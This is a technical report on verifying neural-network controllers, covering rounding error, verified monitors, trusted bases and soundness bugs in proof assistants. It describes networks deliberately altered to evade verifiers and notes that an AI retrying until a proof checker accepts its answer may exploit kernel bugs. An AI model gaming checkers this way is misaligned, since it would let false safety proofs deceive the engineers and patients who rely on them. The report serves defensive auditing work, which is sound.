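| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 h | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
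| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

In one unsafe case, the network issued a climb advisory and then reversed it, which led to a near collision six seconds later. The result for "do not climb" needed the exact check of polynomial conditions, because the linear approximation alone produced false counterexamples. When the other aircraft was climbing or descending, Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples even for the two networks that were safe in level flight.

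In another of their examples, they trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind, and it completed 30,000 test steps without a crash. N³V then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The dangerous sequences of gusts were so unlikely under the simulator's random wind that none occurred in the test.

Similarly, Prebet and colleagues proved a highway-driving envelope safe for a single lane, then found many counterexamples in networks trained in a standard simulator. They attribute part of the problem to differences between the simulator and its written specification.

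VerSAILLE handles more complex properties than the Vehicle proofs, but its two halves are not joined inside a proof assistant. Vehicle's language can already express nonlinear properties. Daggitt and colleagues say the remaining obstacle is that existing nonlinear verifiers do not yet support VNN-LIB 2.0, the standard format Vehicle needs to communicate with them.

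## Carrying the proof over to the controller that runs

Most of the theorems so far are about the exact network N. The device runs code that rounds, so it computes a slightly different function, N̂. For a theorem to apply to the device, someone must show that N̂ stays close enough to N or that N̂ itself has the property the theorem needs. Otherwise, the device must run N itself in exact arithmetic.

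### Why the code computes a different function

The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of its terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 16,777,216, 1 and 1 from left to right gives 16,777,216, because rounding removes each 1 in turn. Adding the two 1s first gives 16,777,218. Each neuron adds up dozens or hundreds of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs handled at once. On a graphics processor, which adds many terms in parallel, the order can change from one run to the next.

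Many processors can also compute a·b + c as a single fused operation, which rounds once at the end instead of after each step. With a = b = 1 + 2^(−12) and c = −(1 + 2^(−11)), two separate 32-bit operations give 0, while the fused one gives the correct answer, 2^(−24).

Small devices often use shorter formats, which round more coarsely and overflow sooner. The largest finite number in the standard 16-bit floating-point format is 65,504. Other devices use fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an implied binary point at a fixed position. On many processors, a fixed-point sum that is too large wraps around to the other end of the range, so 100 + 50 gives −106 in signed 8-bit arithmetic. This could make a controller steer hard left when it should steer hard right.

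Rounding can also destroy general properties of a function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function defined as x/(1 + |x|). The exact function increases everywhere, but in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and a slightly smaller value at about 15.000003.

### Verified networks that fail in deployment

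*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact network's output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed code can produce. Rounding outward guarantees only theoretical soundness. In the sum above, interval arithmetic that adds the two 1s first does not round, so its lower and upper bounds are both 16,777,218. A device that adds from left to right returns a number outside these bounds.

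Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic and methods based on linear bounds and zonotopes can all fail in this way whenever the device may add in any order. Interval bounds do contain the device's result if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules as the device.

A test of existing tools used versions of a handwritten-digit recognition network that were altered so that their behaviour depends on the arithmetic used to run them. Two versions are sensitive to precision and three to the order of summation. An altered network classifies 98.11% of the test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others.

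They ran the three order-sensitive networks in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor and batches of 1 or 10 images. One network misbehaved in five environments, another in one, and the last in none. Increasing the batch size from 1 to 10 alone stopped the misbehaviour in three cases and caused it in one.

They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images:

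| What the altered network reacts to | Configurations that detected the problem |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of summation, easiest to detect | 10 of 10 |
| Order of summation, harder | 4 of 10 |
| Order of summation, hardest | 0 of 10 |

A proof in exact arithmetic would not have exposed the two harder order-sensitive networks, because both behave normally when computed exactly. All the altered networks were built to deceive, so the study shows what a malicious supplier could do but doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces such a network.

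### Bounding the rounding error of a layer

One remedy is to prove a bound on the difference between N̂ and N. In the standard error model, every addition or multiplication returns the exact result times (1 + δ), where |δ| is at most a constant u, called the unit roundoff. Products very close to zero have an additional tiny error, which the formulas below omit. For the sum of n products w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, the model gives

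|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γₙ·(|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|), where γₙ = (1 + u)^n − 1.

When nu is small, γₙ is about nu. The bound holds for every order of summation and for fused operations, which only remove roundings. It can be much larger than the result when large positive and negative products cancel.

For example, the rule that exactly cancels the crosswind car's predicted movement is a single layer, y = −16a + 8b + 4, where a and b are the rescaled current and previous readings, both between 0.09375 and 0.90625.

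1. The absolute values of the two products add up to at most 24·0.90625 = 21.75.
2. The error of their sum is therefore at most γ₂·21.75, or about 43.5u.
3. Adding the offset 4 rounds once more, with an error of at most about (21.75 + 4)u = 25.75u.

The total is about 69u:

| Format | u | Bound on the error in the action |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2^(−53) | 0.000000000000008 |
| 32-bit | 2^(−24) | 0.000004 |
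| 16-bit | 2^(−11) | 0.034 |
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer digits but a wider range | 2^(−8) | 0.27 |

The true error is smaller, because multiplying by 16 or 8 causes no rounding error in binary. Computing a and b from the sensor readings increases the bound by about a third.

In a deeper network, each layer passes on the error it receives and adds some of its own. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, proves a formula for this in Rocq. Let D be a bound on the error entering a ReLU layer with n inputs, and r a bound on the length of the exact input vector. The error leaving the layer is then at most

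(‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖)·D + κ‖|W|‖·r + u‖b‖, where κ = γₙ + u(1 + γₙ).

Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector, and |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The first term is the incoming error after amplification, and the others are new rounding errors. The formula holds only if nothing overflows, so the method first checks that no sum in the layer can exceed the largest number in the format. ReLU adds no rounding error, but tanh does, and the theory excludes tanh.

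Murray applied the method to classifiers, where the last step compares the scores of different classes. For a controller, applying the formula to the last layer as well gives a bound e on the error in the action.

The drop in the share of images certified as robust varied widely between networks. With 32-bit arithmetic, the share that the method could certify fell from 95.74% to 95.50% for handwritten digits, but from 46.12% to 18.90% for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Comparing each run with a 64-bit run tightened the bounds and raised the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%. With 16-bit arithmetic, the method could not certify any images.

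The calculation does not need exact arithmetic. Bounding the norms of the CIFAR-10 network's weight matrices had taken tens of hours with exact fractions. Murray did it in 19.5 seconds using 64-bit numbers and a running bound on the rounding error, and proved that the result is never below the true norm. But the program implementing the method is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

Murray also searched for rounding failures in three ordinary networks that an exact certifier had approved. The search found none among the test images at the usual size of input change, but failures did exist for changes of about two millionths or less. Murray then deliberately changed the weights to magnify rounding errors. The search now found failures for 24 to 370 certified images per network, although the exact certifier still approved them.

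### Adding the error to the safety proof

Once e is known, we can treat rounding as a disturbance d(k) in the controller's output. The closed loop becomes x(k+1) = f(x(k), N(x(k)) + d(k)), and the proof must hold for every sequence of errors with |d(k)| ≤ e. A larger e can also cover errors from an imprecise motor.

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends VerSAILLE in this way. In its introductory example, a robot at distance p from a wall chooses a velocity v towards the wall at least once every T seconds. If the robot can only drive forwards, any v ≥ 0 with Tv ≤ p is safe in exact arithmetic. At p = 0 this leaves only v = 0, so any positive error causes a crash. Braking earlier does not help, because repeated small errors could still push the robot into the wall.

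If the robot can also reverse, it has a safe action in every state as long as the error is at most half its top speed. Teuber and colleagues call a control envelope robust if every state in the invariant has at least one permitted action that stays safe under every possible error. They check robustness before examining any network, because no network can pass if the envelope is not robust.

The network then has to choose such an action in every state. The robot example uses the formula v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10) in place of a network, with T = 1. The distance reading and the computed velocity may each be wrong by up to 0.25. At the wall, the reading can therefore be as high as 0.25, which gives a velocity of about −0.256. An error of 0.25 in the computed velocity raises this to about −0.006, so the robot still does not move forwards.

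A tool called Daisy then generates fixed-point code with a guaranteed error bound. Its 32-bit version of the formula has an error of at most 0.0000054 and takes 68 clock cycles. Because the proof allows an error of 0.25, Daisy can reduce the numbers to at most 17 bits, and the code then takes 30 cycles.

Teuber and colleagues also applied the method to four networks:

| Network | Verification without errors | Verification with errors | Clock cycles |
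|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration in a range | 2.02 min | 9.3 min | 567 |
| Cruise control, three possible accelerations | 59 s | 1 min | 579 |
| Aircraft advice after "do not climb" | 18.92 min | 27.45 min | 655 |
| Aircraft advice after "do not descend" | 15.75 min | 19.1 min | 656 |

The original envelope for the first cruise control network was not robust because it allowed states in which only braking at exactly the maximum rate avoids a crash. The envelope had to be revised and proved safe again. The revised version tolerates an error of 1.0 in the acceleration.

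The other three networks choose from a list of actions by comparing scores. Rounding can change the choice when two scores are almost equal, so both actions must be safe in those cases. If all numbers had the same length, the aircraft networks needed 42-bit numbers to guarantee a small enough error.

### How much rounding each proof can absorb

The crosswind proof requires the network to stay within 1.25 of the ideal rule. If a verifier proves that the exact network stays within 1.2, rounding can add at most 0.05. A network with the same rounding error as the single layer above would meet that limit in the standard 16-bit format but not in bfloat16. The single-layer rule itself could run in bfloat16, because without rounding it matches the ideal rule exactly, so its rounding error can be as large as 1.25.

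The vancomycin proof leaves less room for rounding error. At concentrations up to 29.7, it still holds if the dose is off by up to about 0.007, because the peak constant was rounded up. Above 29.7, the network's output is below 0.001, and the software replaces any dose below 0.001 with 0. If rounding raises an output of 0.0009999 to 0.001, the software gives the dose, and the concentration can slightly exceed 30. This would not matter to a patient, but it makes the theorem false for the deployed code.

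Raising the software's cut-off to 0.002 fixes this for errors of up to 0.001. Even 32-bit arithmetic is not guaranteed to stay within that limit. The last layer adds 64 products, and if their absolute values total 300, the error bound for that layer alone is about 0.0011.

Lyapunov proofs lose their slack near the equilibrium. Take the loop x(k+1) = x(k)/2 with an error of at most e in each action:

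|x(k+1)| ≤ |x(k)|/2 + e, and therefore |x(k)| ≤ |x(0)|/2^k + 2e.

The function V(x) = x² is guaranteed to decrease only where |x| > 2e, so the proof establishes only practical stability, meaning that the state approaches the interval [−2e, 2e].

The size of the neighbourhood depends heavily on how tight the estimate is. For states between −1 and 1, a cruder argument bounds the next value of V by V(x)/4 + e + e². With e = 10^(−6), this bound shows only that the state approaches the interval from −0.0012 to 0.0012, which is almost 600 times as wide as the interval from −2e to 2e.

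Some controllers still converge fully despite rounding. The two-neuron controller has no offsets, so its floating-point error shrinks along with the state. In 32-bit arithmetic the error is at most about 10^(−7)·|x|, so each step still roughly halves a positive state, until the numbers become too small for the format. Fixed-point code and networks with offsets can lose this property because their errors might not shrink near the equilibrium.

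Osinenko argues that treating computational errors as noise is not always enough. Some controllers solve an optimisation problem at every step, and their stability proofs allow for noise but still assume that the computer finds the exact optimum. Adding a disturbance to the action does not remove that assumption. The objection applies less to a trained ReLU network, which only multiplies, adds and takes maxima.

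### Verifying the floating-point code

A second remedy is to prove the required property directly for the code. A software verifier searches for an input that makes the program violate a given claim. It models the program's arithmetic bit by bit, including rounding and the order of operations. The crosswind theorem holds for any function with the required property, so it would apply to the rounded network without a separate error bound.

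Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, a verifier gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, an incorrect answer for 3%, and no definite answer for the rest.

| Type of program | Number | Average correct | Average incorrect |
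|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Networks built for the benchmark | 380 | 6–10%, depending on type | 0–4% |
| Networks trained by reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Networks that estimate probability densities | 35 | 0% | 0% |

The reinforcement learning programs are closest to this report's subject, since their networks balance a pole on a cart, fly in formation and dock a spacecraft. CBMC was the only verifier to solve any of them, and it solved 80 of 296. Over the whole benchmark, CBMC gave 371 correct answers, of which 305 were counterexamples and only 66 were proofs of safety. It also reported 121 errors that did not exist.

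False alarms waste time, but wrong "safe" answers are dangerous, and PeSCo gave ten of them. ESBMC solved 162 programs with no mistakes, but in one family of test networks it mostly solved only those with four neurons per layer. Its 2025 version solved 231 programs with ten mistakes, and its 2026 version solved 114 with none.

Part of the difficulty is that C does not fully specify functions such as exp and tanh, so the last digits of their results depend on the library. Adding the source code of one library removed almost all of CBMC's wrong answers on the 180 programs that use these functions, but it also reduced the number of programs for which CBMC gave a definite answer from 169 to 57. *TorchLean*'s bit-level model of 32-bit arithmetic could in principle support similar proofs in Lean.

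### VeriPhy and verified monitors

An engineer can also leave the network's code unverified and verify a small program that checks each action before the machine carries it out. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, built an automatic route from a safety proof to machine code of this kind:

1. The engineer proves a control envelope safe in KeYmaera X.
2. ModelPlex, the tool that VerSAILLE also uses, derives a monitor that tests whether an action lies within the envelope. If it does not, a proved fallback action replaces it.
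3. Intervals of 32-bit integers replace the real numbers. A proof in Isabelle/HOL shows that these intervals always contain the true values.
4. CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, turns the result into machine code.

When the monitor computes with intervals, its test can return true, false or unknown. The machine carries out the proposed action only if the result is true, and uses the fallback otherwise. Rounding can therefore make a robot stop unnecessarily, but it cannot let an unsafe action through.

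Bohrer and colleagues tested this on a small robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s and at most 220 milliseconds between decisions. The robot can travel up to 5.5 cm in that time, so the monitor lets it keep driving only if the obstacle is at least that far away. The longest distance in the test, 75 cm, fits into 20 bits when measured in micrometres. When a faulty controller sped up near the obstacle, the fallback took over about 4.6 cm away from it, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away.

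This robot only drives forwards, like the one whose envelope Teuber and colleagues found not to be robust. Rounding does no harm because the fallback velocity is 0, which an integer represents exactly. A motor that moved slowly forwards at a command of 0 would still be a problem.

The controllers in the test were simple programs, but a neural network could replace them, because the safety theorem does not depend on how the proposed action was chosen. The theorem assumes that the environment behaves as modelled. A second monitor raises an alarm if the sensor readings do not fit the model, after which the guarantee no longer applies. The theorem also does not show that the robot reaches its goal, since a robot that always used the fallback would be safe without ever moving.

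### Running the proof as a program

The third remedy is to run a program extracted from a constructive proof. The theorem is then about the function that the program computes, so the proof needs no model of rounding. A motor command must still have finitely many digits, so the program stops at a chosen precision, and the engineer can set the error e as small as the motor's own resolution. ROSCoq takes this approach to robot control, but Bohrer and colleagues note that its machine code is not verified.

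Exact evaluation takes less computation on a device than in a simulation. In a simulated loop the fractions get longer at every step, but a device starts each step from a new sensor reading of fixed length, so long fractions carry over only if the controller has internal memory. A network the size of the vancomycin controller needs about 18,000 multiplications and additions per action, on numbers of perhaps 100 to 200 binary digits. If we assume each operation takes 100 nanoseconds, one action takes just under 2 milliseconds.

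Konečný, Park and Thies timed the programs they extracted, but none of those programs runs a network. Their root finder took 3.57 seconds to compute a root to a thousand digits. The cruise control model allows 0.1 seconds between decisions, and the VeriPhy robot took 0.18 to 0.22 seconds per cycle, mostly to read its distance sensor. Finding such a root at every step would therefore take too long for either system. A controller needs only a few digits, but the timings do not show how much faster the root finder would be at that precision.

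Fixed-point code is much faster. The first cruise control network, which is larger than the vancomycin controller, runs in 567 cycles, or less than 6 microseconds at 100 MHz.

The program also has to finish on time at every step. For a ReLU network, the modulus fixes the required precision in advance, so an engineer can bound the running time. A program that compares real numbers may take longer when they are almost equal. Automatic memory management can also cause delays, so VeriPhy cleans up its memory after every control cycle.

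A constructive stability proof can help set the deadline. Many controllers hold each action for a fixed time, and the proof can include a calculation of the longest time allowed. Osinenko reports a limit of 1 millisecond for a controller that keeps a vehicle's wheels from slipping. At the assumed speed, exact evaluation of the vancomycin-sized network would miss that deadline.

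## Listing what is still trusted

A finished proof about a controller still depends on software, files and assumptions that nobody has proved correct. Together they form the trusted base: everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. An engineer who receives a claimed proof can work out its trusted base without following the proof itself:

1. Read the theorem statement and every definition it uses.
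2. List the axioms behind the theorem.
3. Find every step that ran as compiled code.
4. Trace the network file from training to the formal definition.
5. Compare the plant model and the sensor assumptions with the physical system.

### The theorem statement

A proof can pass every check even if its theorem is misstated. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives an example in two lines of Lean. The first line redefines addition on the natural numbers as multiplication, and the second proves "1 + 0 = 0". The project builds, a tool that rechecks proofs in the kernel accepts it, and Lean prints the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is valid because the theorem now means 1·0 = 0.

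A reader can find such errors by opening each definition and calculating a few values, but an error may not show at every value. For the crosswind car's rescaling, the printed s + 4/8 and the intended (s + 4)/8 both give 0.5 at s = 0, but at s = 4 they give 4.5 and 1.

Definitions in a paper's prose can be wrong too. Sirman and colleagues first define safety as the existence of a list of doses that keeps the concentration within the limit. Giving no drug satisfies this definition, so it holds whatever the controller does. Their Rocq theorem avoids this problem because it is about the doses the network computes.

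With a Lean tool listed on Reservoir, a person has to read only the definitions and the theorem. The user writes these in one file and leaves the proof blank, and whoever proves the theorem supplies the proof in a second file. The tool compares the two files, rechecks every declaration in the kernel and rejects any axiom other than Lean's three standard ones.

### The axioms

The command *#print axioms* in Lean, or *Print Assumptions* in Rocq, lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those deep inside a library. For Keller's geometry theorem, Lean prints three names:

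- *propext*: equivalent propositions are equal
- *Classical.choice*: an object can be chosen from any type that has one
- *Quot.sound*: related objects become equal when Lean merges them into one

If part of the proof were missing, the list would also contain *sorryAx*.

If a theorem uses Vehicle's Rocq file for the vancomycin controller, its list of trusted items should include the network and the three conditions on it. Rute (2025) reckons that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

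Some assumptions appear in the theorem's statement rather than in the list of axioms. In the Rocq code in Sirman and colleagues' paper, the network property is a hypothesis inside a section, which is a block of code with shared assumptions. When the section ends, Rocq turns the hypothesis into a premise of the theorem, and *Print Assumptions* no longer lists it. Isabelle/HOL's locales work similarly. An auditor therefore has to check the premises as well as the axioms.

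### Compiled steps

An axiom report shows whether a Lean proof uses *native_decide*, because *native_decide* adds an axiom. It doesn't show whether a Rocq proof uses the virtual machine, which Rocq treats as part of the kernel, so the auditor has to search the source code for commands such as *vm_compute*.

The Agda proof for the crosswind car depends on a different kind of step outside Agda. In the listing by Daggitt and colleagues, the generated file turns on an option that lets Agda run other programs while it checks a proof. Agda then calls Vehicle, which looks up the stored result from Marabou.

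An error in compiled code goes unnoticed unless someone repeats the calculation another way, for example by having the kernel evaluate a few small cases. *TorchLean* makes some of this trusted code explicit by connecting its GPU routines to Lean through declared interfaces, and it does not claim to have verified the routines.

A program proved correct still depends on the code underneath it. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (shared by bumbledraven, 2026) describes two faults affecting such a program. One allowed a denial-of-service attack, because the specification did not cover that behaviour. The other was a memory error in Lean's C++ runtime, which the proof assumes to be correct.

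### The network file

Exporting a network to ONNX can change it, and the verifier checks only the exported file. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematical definition of what each operation computes. Its documentation describes convolution in a single sentence and refers readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for details of some operations. Two programs could therefore both follow the documentation and compute different functions.

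An auditor cannot detect an export error from Vehicle's stored hash, but can look for one by running the trained network, the exported file and the formal definition on the same inputs. The outputs should differ by no more than the rounding error. This test catches swapped inputs or a missing layer, though it can miss an error that affects only rare inputs. With Vehicle, the auditor can compare only the trained network and the exported file, because the proof assistant has no definition of the network.

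The two papers on the vancomycin controller differ on this point. In the specification by Sirman and colleagues, Vehicle subtracts a mean from each input and divides by a standard deviation before it calls the network. In the Rocq file that Daggitt and colleagues print, the corresponding function passes the inputs on unchanged. Both can be right if the papers use different network files. If someone combined the network file from one paper with the specification from the other, the axioms would describe the wrong function.

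### The physical system

No proof assistant can detect an unrealistic plant model, because every proof takes the model as given. Only measurements of the real system can reveal such an error.

An auditor should check several things in the vancomycin model. Sirman and colleagues trained their network to give a dose every 12 hours, but the Rocq file sets the interval to 2, without a unit. If 2 units are 12 hours, the elimination rate of 3.5 per unit means half the drug is eliminated in about 1.2 hours. In real patients this usually takes several hours, even with healthy kidneys.

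With a half-life of 5 hours and the other constants unchanged, the largest first dose that the network property permits would raise the concentration to about 49, above the limit of 30. The model also describes an oral dose, but doctors treat severe infections with vancomycin infusions because the gut absorbs very little of the drug. The theorem is still true of the model, which Sirman and colleagues call simplified.

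Sensor assumptions need a similar comparison. The crosswind theorem assumes no reading is ever off by more than 0.25, so the auditor should compare the sensor with a more accurate instrument, including in bad weather and after long use. A few good readings would not be enough, since the assumption must hold for every reading.

### What exact arithmetic removes

Exact arithmetic removes rounding in the argument from the trusted base. If the kernel or a proved checker calculates with fractions, nobody has to trust that the errors in a long calculation were too small to matter. The following items remain:

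- the kernel, which could accept a false proof
- the hardware that runs the kernel and the controller
- the import of the network file
- the specification
- the plant model

A random hardware fault during checking is the easiest of these to deal with, because it is unlikely to recur when someone repeats the check on another machine.

Fast exact arithmetic can also make the kernel larger. According to *Lean4Lean*, a project to verify a proof checker for Lean, nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. Lean 4's developers then extended the kernel for speed, adding features such as arithmetic on very large whole numbers, and introduced some soundness bugs. Keller's exact calculations are fast enough to be practical partly because the kernel has this arithmetic.

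### The published results, link by link

The table divides each result into five links. "Kernel" means a proof assistant's kernel has checked the link, or the definition is written out in the proof assistant's logic. "Program" means a program outside the kernel handles the link, "axiom" means the proof assumes it, and "absent" means the published work does not cover it. The arithmetic column covers rounding in the argument, not in the deployed code.

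| Result | Network definition | Network property | Closed-loop argument | Arithmetic | Running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor benchmark, alpha,beta-CROWN | Program | Program | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Crosswind car and vancomycin controller, Vehicle with Rocq | Axiom | Axiom | Kernel | Kernel for the plant, axiom for the network | Absent |
| Cruise control, VerSAILLE | Program | Program | Kernel, joined to the network on paper | Kernel for the plant only | Program |
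| Collision-avoidance network, Imandra checker | Program | Program, with a proof that the checker is sound | Absent | Program, in exact numbers | Absent |
| Controller study, *TorchLean* | Kernel | Absent | Absent | Program | Absent |
| Polynomial loops, Minlog with conformlog | Absent | Absent | Kernel | Kernel | Absent |
| Robot with a monitor, VeriPhy | Absent | Absent | Kernel | Kernel | Kernel |

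The quadrotor benchmark is the purely numerical result. A program has checked that V decreases on certain rings of states, but no formal theorem connects this to the quadrotor's trajectories.

None of these results verifies every link, and none includes a kernel-checked proof of a network property. VeriPhy comes closest to verifying the other links, but it proves nothing about a network.

The rows cannot be combined directly, because they concern different systems and their proof assistants use different logics and definitions of the real numbers. Every connection between them would need its own proof.

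Imandra may offer the shortest route to a more complete result, since it already has a closed-loop proof for the crosswind car and a proved checker for Marabou's certificates. Daggitt and colleagues envisage importing Marabou's proofs into Imandra together with an executable version of the network. This would replace the axiom about the network with a result from a proved checker, but it would still not cover the running code.

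### Soundness bugs in proof assistants

A soundness bug lets a proof assistant accept a proof of a false statement. Researchers found several in the summer of 2026, some with AI.

On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting the bug required running a malicious metaprogram (a program that constructs proofs) in the same process as the kernel. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

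A more serious bug became public three days later, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. According to the developers' account, which skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later.

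The kernel had not fully checked nested inductive types, such as a tree whose nodes contain lists of smaller trees. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), this bug could also get past comparator. Nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, did not have the bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the Lean bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

An axiom report does not reveal kernel soundness bugs. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) presents a proof of 0 = 1 that uses no axioms and passes full kernel checking.

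Rocq had a comparable problem. It sorts types into levels called universes and checks these levels to rule out certain paradoxes. A user can switch this check off inside a module. VulnCheck explains in *Rocq Prover Through Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* that the kernel kept accepting forbidden terms after the module ended, even though Rocq reported that the check was on again. This bug, too, lets a user prove a contradiction without adding axioms.

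Another Rocq bug was in the guard checker, which must reject recursive functions that might never finish, because they can be used to prove anything. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* reports that the checker accepted some such functions that call one another. The Coq developers keep a public list of critical bugs since version 8.0, starting with those they have not fixed.

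Faults outside the kernel can mislead a user just as badly. While testing GPT-5.6 for code review, the security company Trail of Bits found an error in the function that Lean uses to extract substrings. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that this error can make Lean's editor display check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem.

Import tools such as Vehicle also have problems. Marabou cannot express strict inequalities, so Vehicle turns a query for a concentration above 30 into a query for 30 or more. Sirman and colleagues call this change unsound. It is harmless when the answer is "verified", because ruling out 30 or more also rules out everything above 30. But a counterexample may be false, because its value could be exactly 30, which is allowed.

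An honest author is unlikely to trigger a kernel bug by accident, because a controller proof uses mostly ordinary lists, fractions and inequalities. A false proof would have to misuse a rare feature in a specific way to be accepted. This argument is weaker when an AI writes the proof, because a system that keeps trying until the checker accepts its answer may find such a bug.

The best protection is to check the same proof with several kernels. In June 2026, Lean (2026) listed four, written in three programming languages, and a website that compares them. Lean's later release notes list external checkers such as nanoda as a safeguard against the bugs that can also get past comparator. Kumar's example shows that even two kernels can fail on the same proof, so an auditor should use the latest versions and keep the proof for later rechecking. Keller's project, for example, fixes its Lean version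 at 4.33.1. That version is newer than the two July releases but still contains the faulty text function, so it would be sensible to also check the project under a patched version.

### Modelling error and rounding error

A common objection to this effort is that the model of the physical system is usually much less accurate than the arithmetic. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote in a mailing-list discussion with Schmalz and others that he had "never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs" in a theorem prover, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models. *Talk on Formal Verification* (Carneiro, 2016) quotes Paulson as knowing of no published machine proof of a false theorem. The bugs of 2026 make the kernel a more serious concern than it was then, but inaccurate plant models remain a problem.

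In the vancomycin controller, modelling error can matter roughly 30,000 times as much as rounding error. By the earlier estimate, 32-bit rounding in the last layer could change a dose by about 0.0011, and so the concentration by less than 0.00005. If a patient eliminates the drug 10% more slowly than the model assumes, the largest permitted first dose raises the concentration to about 31.4, which is 1.4 above the limit.

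The usual reply is that a proof can avoid rounding error, while modelling error can only be bounded and tested. No finite set of measurements can prove a model right, but an engineer can choose a range for each uncertain constant, prove safety across all of those ranges, and test whether the real system stays within them.

To cover patients who eliminate the drug up to 10% more slowly, Marabou could check the network with a peak concentration of 0.0436 per unit of dose instead of 0.041535. The largest permitted first dose would fall from about 722 to 688, but the closed-loop proof would not have to change. Clinical data would be needed to show whether patients stay within the 10%.

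The objection is right about where most of the engineering effort should go. But a rounding error in the verifier can make the theorem false, whereas an unrealistic model leaves a true theorem about the wrong system. Rounding errors can also have large effects, as Szász and colleagues showed with their altered networks.

An exact check has to run only once for each network and property, but the model needs testing for as long as the machine is in use, because parts wear out and patients change. VeriPhy's second monitor does some of this testing during operation by comparing sensor readings with the model.
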